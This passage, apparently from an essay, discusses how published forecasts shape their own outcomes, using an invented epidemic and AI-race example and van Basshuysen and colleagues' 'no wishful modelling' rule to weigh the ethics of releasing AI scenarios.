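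Accuracy can't distinguish a helpful warning from a harmful one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an epidemic has a 60% chance of overwhelming hospitals if nobody publishes a forecast, and that every percentage point in a published forecast lowers the chance by half a point. Suppose also that a reckless AI race has a 20% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and that every published point raises it by half a point. In both cases, the only forecast that is still accurate after publication is 40%:

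Epidemic: 60% − (½ × 40%) = 40%

AI race: 20% + (½ × 40%) = 40%

Over many such cases, both forecasters would get the same Brier score, even though one has cut the danger by a third and the other has doubled it.

Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest judging a model partly by its effects, but only afterwards. Their rule of "no wishful modelling" says that nobody should build or choose a model for the reaction it will provoke. LSE's *How models change the world and what we should do about it* (2021), a short version of the argument, adds that people disagree about which outcomes are desirable. The rule also applies to AI scenarios, so an author shouldn't make a date earlier to frighten governments or later to calm a race.

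Van Basshuysen and colleagues' provisional rule implies that a scenario's effects should have no bearing on whether to release it, which is harder to accept. An author who expects a story to start a race can keep it private without falsifying anything. But if authors publish only the scenarios whose effects they like, readers will get a distorted picture of what the authors believe. Van Basshuysen and colleagues also recommend building people's reactions into the model, which would at least let readers see the problem. For an AI scenario, that could mean describing what a rival government does after reading it.

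"Better safe than sorry" is the COVID lesson that applies least well to AI. A modeller who overstated an epidemic could at least expect frightened people to infect fewer others, even if the restrictions also did harm. But predicting that AI will arrive sooner than it does won't necessarily make anyone safer.
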